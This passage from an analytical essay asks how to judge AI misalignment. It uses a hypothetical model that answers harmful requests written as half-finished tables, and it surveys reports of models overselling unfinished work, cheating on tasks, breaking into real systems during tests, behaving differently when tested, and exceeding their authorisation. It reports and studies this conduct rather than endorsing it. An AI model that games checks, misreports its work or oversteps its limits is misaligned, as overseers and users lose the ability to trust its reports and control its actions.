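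This resembles the moral disengagement that Bandura described in people, but the resemblance doesn't show that the models knew they were doing wrong. Their earlier training had rewarded them for following the rules, so they may have learned to mention the rules before any answer, harmful or not. The experiment also doesn't show that the excuses caused the harmful answers, since the original model learned to give about as many harmful answers with far fewer excuses.

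But the excuses do show that the rules hadn't disappeared, because a model that had forgotten its rule against causing harm would have no reason to argue about what the rule covers. The same may be true of the bookkeeper's excuses about forgotten money. Remembering the rule doesn't help the victims much in either case, and reminding the models of their constitution didn't bring their refusals back to the earlier level.

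Khursheed and colleagues suggest that rewards which conflict with a model's rules may help explain some real incidents, such as one in which a Claude model kept attacking real computer systems after arguing that the systems were only simulated. This is plausible, but their experiment was much more artificial. They used one fairly small model, rewarded the harm directly, and put the trigger in half of the requests. They also penalised harmful answers to requests without the trigger, so it isn't surprising that the models kept refusing those requests.

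Their second experiment had no such penalty. They trained models on coding tasks that could be passed by cheating, and the original model's rate of cheating on one set of impossible tasks rose from 3% to 38%. The models with a constitution also learned to cheat on such tasks, but on written tasks unrelated to code, they still cheated about half as often as the original model. None of the models became extremely misaligned. So a harmful habit can stay fairly narrow even when nobody has trained the model to confine it.

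### What a tester should look for after finding one fault

The experiments show that harmful dispositions tend to develop together in training, but not that they must. So how much a tester should worry about the model that fills in half-finished tables depends on where its exception came from.

If the developers forgot to include tables among their examples of refusals, nobody rewarded the model for doing harm. The experiments on emergent misalignment then give little reason to expect harmful behavior elsewhere, because all of them involved training on harmful answers. Marks and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which meaningless strings of characters can make a model comply with harmful requests. They doubt that the Assistant is the sort of character who would help anyone who typed such a string. They think the string disrupts the way the model portrays the Assistant, roughly as getting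 an author drunk might change how a character in his story behaves. A table might work similarly, though it could also make the request look like routine clerical work.

If someone trained the model to fill in harmful tables, a tester has more reason to look for other faults. Ordinary conversations lack the trigger, so a better test is to put harmless questions into half-finished tables. For example, one column could list common injuries, with an empty column headed "first aid". If the model fills it with sound advice, its fault is probably limited to complying with harmful requests in that form. If it gives advice that would make a burn worse, the table has triggered a much broader disposition to do harm, and a filter that blocks only dangerous requests would let those answers through.

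## Deciding when to call an AI system misaligned

Suppose the only known fault of the model in the running case is that it complies with harmful requests written as half-finished tables. When testers put harmless questions in that form, it answers them all well. Whether to call the model misaligned depends on whether its developer goes by how often it behaves badly, how badly it can behave, what it is trying to do, or whether people can safely rely on it for a particular job.

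### Four standards applied to the half-finished table

If one conversation in 100,000 contains a harmful request in a half-finished table, and the model complies 90% of the time, it gives harmful answers in 9 conversations per million. A developer who goes by the average rate of bad behaviour would call this model very well aligned, and would rank it far above one that never helps a criminal but invents a fact in 1% of its answers.

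An average depends on which conversations go into it. If testers write 1,000 harmful requests and put 100 of them into tables, the same model fails on about 90 of the 1,000, or 9%. Anthropic has made a similar point about its own tests. According to Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, the company wrote that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on tests that somebody built.

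Models may also recognise tests and behave differently in them. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reports that Anthropic thinks its models may do this more consistently than researchers believe. A model that behaved well only when it recognised a test would have an excellent average test score. But its harmful disposition wouldn't be narrow, because it would be triggered whenever the model didn't recognise a test, which covers nearly all of its real work.

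The developer could instead judge a model by its worst behaviour in any foreseeable situation. The table model fails this standard because it gives accurate help with weapons, no matter how rarely. The standard resembles the extremity account of evil, on which one sufficiently extreme vice can make someone evil. But if every meaningless string that can make a model misbehave counts as foreseeable, almost every model is misaligned and the term no longer distinguishes between models. A half-finished table is foreseeable on any reasonable reading, since people make tables every day and someone whose request was refused may well try one.

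The table model's aims are harder to determine. Testers could show it a table it has just completed and ask whether it should have filled in the cells. If it immediately answers no, it can recognise the harm, so ignorance doesn't explain why it filled them in. But recognising harm when asked is different from aiming at it. The model doesn't steer other conversations towards weapons, and it may just be completing a pattern. It also does exactly what the user wants and departs only from what the developer intends. Judged by its aims, it probably isn't misaligned, unless somebody deliberately trained the exception into it.

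Someone choosing a model for a particular job can ask whether it would be safe to use there. An accounts department could safely use the table model to complete invoices if its three trusted employees never ask for anything harmful. The model would not be safe as a public chatbot, because anyone could send it a harmful request in a table. Safety in a particular job has little to do with alignment, just as locking up a violent man makes other people safer without improving him, but the buyer still needs to know about it.

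### Why a narrow trigger is less reassuring at scale

Suppose people hold 100 million conversations a day with the table model. The trigger then comes up 1,000 times a day, and the model gives about 900 harmful answers:

100,000,000 × 1/100,000 × 0.9 = 900

If a bookkeeper would steal whenever a certain trigger came up, and it came up with one client in 100,000, she would have a 0.15% chance of meeting it among 150 clients and would probably retire without stealing anything. But all copies of the model share one disposition, so one of them meets the trigger about every 86 seconds.

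The trigger may not stay rare, either, because people who want help with a weapon can choose how to word their request, whereas people who are robbed because they have dementia didn't choose their condition. If someone posts the table trick online and such requests become ten times as common, the model will give 9,000 harmful answers a day.

Even so, a tester who read 100,000 randomly chosen conversations would have a 41% chance of seeing no harmful answer.

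Not every harmful answer leads to an injury, because many people who ask are only curious and others couldn't follow the instructions. If one answer in 100 did, there would be 9 injuries a day, or more than 3,000 a year. But the developer can apply a single correction to every copy at once, which is impossible for anyone trying to reform people.

The measured rate of a harmful behavior can depend heavily on which cases are counted. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty set-up had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, a rate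 of about one in 47,000. It later searched roughly 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found only the same four incidents at that level of severity, or about one in 120 million.

The larger search is reassuring about Claude's other behavior. But most of the added transcripts probably didn't combine a hacking task with a live connection, so they are weak evidence of how Claude behaves when both are present. The search could also have missed something, because it relied on Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged.

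### Greenblatt's case that current systems are misaligned

The table model's fault is rare and grave. In April 2026, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt described a milder and much more common one in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. He argued that AI systems often oversell their work, play down problems, stop before finishing, and cheat, mostly on large or difficult tasks whose results are hard to check.

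He drew mainly on his own work with two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which he often left running unsupervised for long periods. He once asked Opus 4.5 to rewrite a program so that it handled its tasks differently and could be interrupted. The model added new versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones, and it tested nothing. The existing tests still passed because the code they tested hadn't changed. The model described the result as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility.

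In another case, a model ran a script to set up some new machines and got errors, but told Greenblatt only that the task was done. He also asked a model to merge several solutions to a problem, one of which had got its high score by blatant cheating. The model didn't mention the cheating until he asked, then did so immediately. On some kinds of very hard task, he saw Opus 4.6 cheat well over half the time.

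Greenblatt tried to stop models from finishing early by making them print a statement that they had completed a checklist. They sometimes printed it when it was false. He still says he hasn't seen Anthropic's models lie in a direct and obviously intentional way, and when he asked whether they had followed all their instructions, they typically admitted that they hadn't.

He thinks the main cause is how developers reward models in training. Suppose an honest report of unfinished work gets 0.4 points, while a polished report that hides the gap gets 1 point if the grader misses it and nothing if the grader notices. Hiding the gap then scores higher on average whenever graders miss more than 40% of such gaps. Training would therefore reward honesty on tasks where a program checks the result and misses only 5% of gaps, but reward concealment on research reports where graders miss 60%. A model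 could learn both habits without having a general aim of deceiving people.

The models' behavior looks a lot like that of the bookkeeper, who is honest with clients who can check. But Greenblatt suspects it comes from a jumble of habits that did well in training, helped along by motivated reasoning. He calls the overall tendency "apparent-success-seeking" and doesn't attribute a coherent bad goal or intentional sabotage to the models.

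He acknowledges that some of his examples may show a lack of ability instead. One model displayed a dataset without mentioning that its questions gave away part of the answer, but it found the flaw as soon as he asked whether there were any issues. Perhaps it hadn't looked for flaws until then, and the question worked as a hint. This explanation fits the failed script less well, because the model had the error messages in front of it.

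His evidence is one expert's experience and what other users told him, and he didn't count failures in a controlled way. He says that his tasks are unusual and that people who work closely with a model on ordinary programming should see these problems much less. In a comment on the post, someone from AI Village, a project that follows AI agents at work, reported similar behaviour. Its agents had marked hacking challenges as completed without solving them and used a chess engine in a tournament against one another.

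Greenblatt's examples might hardly count if we judged AI systems by their average rate of misbehavior over all users. His conclusion depends more on what the systems are trying to do and what people will rely on them for. He denies that they are really trying to do what they are supposed to do, and he expects AI companies to eventually hand over most safety research to AI systems. That research is hard to check, so a model could be reliable enough to build a website and still be unfit for safety research.

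### Whether the failures share an aim

Another way to look for bad goals is to measure how consistently a model fails. *The Blind Spot in AI Safety* (Kinne, 2026) describes work by Anthropic researchers who compared a model's answers over many attempts at the same problem. Failures are systematic if the model is wrong in the same way each time, and scattered if the errors vary. The researchers found that failures became more scattered as tasks got harder, and predicted that future AI failures would be more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

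Kinne accepts the measurements but objects that they rely on tests with known answers, which much of the work that matters doesn't have. Another difficulty is that the table model fails in the same way nearly every time, although it may have no bad goal. Greenblatt's models, by contrast, gave varied excuses for stopping early, such as a time limit that didn't exist or a gap they had left for "future work", but all of the excuses helped the work look finished.

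### What Anthropic claims about its models

Anthropic described Opus 4.5 at its release as broadly well-aligned, with low rates of undesirable behaviour. That is mostly a claim about averages, so Greenblatt's experience on unusual tasks doesn't directly contradict it. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* claimed that the model had no dangerous coherent misaligned goals and only limited, context-dependent misalignment. Greenblatt agrees about the goals, but he objects that anyone who read Anthropic's assessments would expect much better behaviour than he saw. He attributes the gap partly to his unusual tasks and partly to Anthropic tuning its models to its own measures, and he suspects that commercial incentives may also play a part.

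Anthropic called a later model, Mythos Preview, its best-aligned so far by a significant margin. Greenblatt guessed from the published evidence that it was somewhat better but not hugely so, and noted that it still cheated on about 20% of impossible tasks after being clearly told not to. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, thought it looked highly aligned by the standards of language models. But he agreed with Anthropic that a model could be the best aligned and still have the most dangerous failures, because people give a more capable model harder tasks and less supervision. For example, if a new model fails half as often as the old one but each failure does five times the damage, the expected damage is two and a half times as great.

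By September 2026, Anthropic had a newer model, Opus 5.5. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that it got the best scores to date on Anthropic's automated audit, which tests a model in thousands of simulated scenarios. Anthropic also found it much less likely than other recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse or that exceed the limits it has been given. The company had extended its tests to longer tasks and impossible ones, which are closer to the work Greenblatt complained about. This is some evidence of improvement, though a model can stay within its limits and still exaggerate what it has done.

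Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, and the model had the best score on Anthropic's broadest alignment test. But in a narrower test, where it worked as an agent without the extra safeguards that Anthropic uses in its products, it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models tested. These results are hard to describe with a single word like "aligned", but they are much less puzzling once we ask which standard each test is meant to check.

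A "low risk" rating doesn't mean that a model is well-aligned. The model could have a serious fault and still pose little risk of catastrophe because it isn't capable enough to cause one, or because monitoring would stop it. The rating can also get worse without any change in the model. Three weeks earlier, Anthropic had raised its estimate of this risk from very low to low in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, explaining that the break-ins during security tests had made it less certain.

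In its argument for the rating, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) treats narrow faults differently from general ones. Anthropic argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive. For unknown misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, it claims only that the expected harm is low, and it adds that some of this misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. The table model's fault would be of this second kind. Anthropic's caution seems right, because even thousands of test scenarios without misbehavior may not include the trigger.

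Outside checks have been limited. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested Opus 5.5 before release, but it studied the model's effect on AI research and didn't try to assess its alignment. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, by METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), examines Anthropic's argument about misalignment. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but they say the company removed nothing and they didn't change their conclusions. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi says METR questions the method but agrees that the risk is low.

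Someone could accept both Anthropic's rating and Greenblatt's description, because a model that exaggerates its work on difficult projects is unlikely to cause a catastrophe this year but still isn't doing what its users want. Anthropic and Greenblatt disagree more about how much a user should infer from the good scores. Greenblatt has the better case for tasks like his, at least with the two models he used, because he reports what happened on such tasks, while the general claims mostly concern other tasks.

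### The comparison with a dishonest colleague

Greenblatt says he would consider a human colleague pathologically dishonest if they behaved as these models do. He adds that traits which go together in people may not go together in AI systems, so the analogy has limits.

The comparison convincingly shows how serious the behaviour is. A manager who found that an employee had reported a failed set-up as finished, and had cheated on half of the hardest assignments, would stop giving that employee work nobody could check. The manager wouldn't need to know anything about the employee's character outside the office. We can reason the same way about the model.

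The comparison with a pathologically dishonest colleague is less convincing as a prediction of how a model will behave. Greenblatt's models usually gave truthful answers when he asked, whereas we might expect such a colleague to keep lying when confronted, and to lie about his expenses too. The colleague also presumably has a motive, such as a bonus or an afternoon off, and remembers what he did yesterday. A model that takes over a project may have only another copy's misleading summary of earlier cheating, so it can repeat a false claim without any intent to deceive.

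The correlations could also be stronger in models than in people. Anthropic trained a model on 80 of its real training tasks in which cheating had occurred or seemed possible, according to ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘*. In simulations, the model then tried to escape its test environment, attack internal systems and change how it was rewarded. It hadn't done anything comparably dangerous before this training, and neither had Anthropic's released models.

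This fits the earlier findings on reward hacking. But Anthropic deliberately concentrated the bad tasks, whereas an ordinary model encounters them among many sound ones. The experiment is a good reason to test a cheating model for more dangerous behaviour, but not to assume that it will show any. Greenblatt's caveat therefore seems right, but his complaint is no less serious, because a false report causes users the same problem whether or not the model would also steal.

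ITmedia also reports that Anthropic suspected two causes of the break-ins during security tests. One was motivated reasoning, in which the model interpreted contrary evidence to fit its belief that nothing was real, and the other was recklessness in pursuing its task. Neither is a wish to harm anyone. But if we ask only whether a model has the wrong goal, we will miss one that pursues the right goal with too little care, so we also have to ask what it is willing to risk.

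### What the values belong to

When discussing models that admit they haven't finished, Greenblatt also raises the possibility that the information was available to the model but not to the persona the user was talking to. In that case, the model as a whole could be more misaligned than the persona. To judge this, we have to know whether we are talking about the model or the persona.

The persona is only one of the characters the trained model can produce. A running instance is one copy of the model working on one conversation or task, with its own record of what has happened so far. The persona, the model and the instance might differ in what they seem to value.

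Suppose the table model's usual persona is kind and honest. In an ordinary conversation, it declines to help with a weapon and sincerely explains why. But when someone sends a half-finished table, the model fills in the harmful answer. If the persona produced that answer, it has a serious fault, and the developer should try to improve its character. The table may instead have disrupted the persona, as a meaningless string might. In that case, the persona may be as good as it seemed, and the developer should find out why the table disrupts it, because more training in kindness might do nothing.

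If the values belong to the trained model, it has its harmful disposition during every friendly conversation, just as the bookkeeper still has hers while working for a client who can check her work. The friendly conversations need not be a deception, because the same model may be really helpful in one condition and harmful in another, with no hidden character behind both.

Most running instances will never receive a harmful table. If the values belong to the instance, these instances resemble the bookkeeper's twin, who has the same disposition but no client with dementia. If the twin's disposition counts against her, an instance that has only written birthday poems has no better character than one that has explained how to build a bomb.

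Instances of the same model can behave differently. Greenblatt found that Opus 4.6 tended to cut corners late in a long task, after it had processed several hundred thousand tokens. He also thinks that models behave worse after seeing bad behaviour in earlier outputs. So an instance can pick up a tendency from its own history that tests of fresh instances might not reveal.

Interviews are an unreliable way to decide whether a model is misaligned. In *Mythos 5.1, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5*, thezvi worries that people who talk to a model at length may take the character they meet for the true one, when it is one mask among many. He has the same worry about Anthropic's own interviews. If the persona sincerely tells a tester that it would never help with a weapon, we learn something about the persona but very little about how the model responds to such requests when tables are involved.

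We may not have to decide what really has values before we decide what to release. A company releases a trained model, and users can bring out whatever that model is disposed to do, so a good persona is not enough to make the release safe. The persona matters more for judging whether the model is trying to do harm. A table might disrupt a good persona, or it might reveal a bad character that had been hiding. These are different kinds of fault, and the second would give testers far more reason to look for other triggers.

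### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI had to apply a standard when deciding whether to release GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to release the model in October in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming tool, but cancelled after internal tests. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained the decision to the *Wall Street Journal*, and other outlets relayed her account.

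According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, Jain said that the model fell short on staying within its "scope and authorisation" and on telling users what work it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that it could continue a task without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe. It did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* says the original report didn't name.

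The model had become less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that this gain didn't make up for the failures. In April, Greenblatt had been fairly confident that within a year models would stop giving up early for no good reason, but much less sure that they would stop overselling their work. One model from another company is only weak support for his prediction, but it suggests that the first problem can improve without the second. Training a model to persist might also make it more likely to push past a limit, and Jain acknowledged that the balance is difficult.

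OpenAI seems mainly to have asked whether people could safely rely on the model for a particular use. It had designed GPT-6.1 Astra to do complex work with less human help. A user who isn't watching depends on the model to stay within what it was permitted to do and to report accurately afterwards, and the model did both badly. The same faults would matter less in a program that suggested one sentence at a time for someone to accept or reject.

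Test scores also mattered, since OpenAI compared the model with its predecessor. But OpenAI didn't let an improvement on laziness cancel the other failures, as a simple average would have. Jain's published explanation also didn't depend on the model having a secret goal. "Deceptive" here meant, at least in part, that the model didn't always report its actions accurately, which could happen for the reasons Greenblatt gives.

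The earlier GPT-6 Astra would also have fared badly under a strict worst-case standard. The UK's AI Security Institute tested it before its public release, in simulated security exercises with OpenAI's standard safeguards off. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model completed an unauthorised attack through other people's software in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It sometimes reasoned that an action was out of bounds and went ahead anyway. The institute noted that the model may have behaved differently because it recognised the simulation. OpenAI could also argue that its safeguards make the released product safer than the model in those tests, but that argument concerns safe use and doesn't change the model's worst behaviour without safeguards.

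OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra from the public, but it plans to find out what caused the decline and to keep refining the underlying model, which may contribute to later versions of GPT-6. It had separately paused training, testing and other work involving tools for its most capable models because an agent had got through a gap in its network restrictions. That pause restricted what OpenAI itself could do with its models, whereas the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra restricted who could use one.
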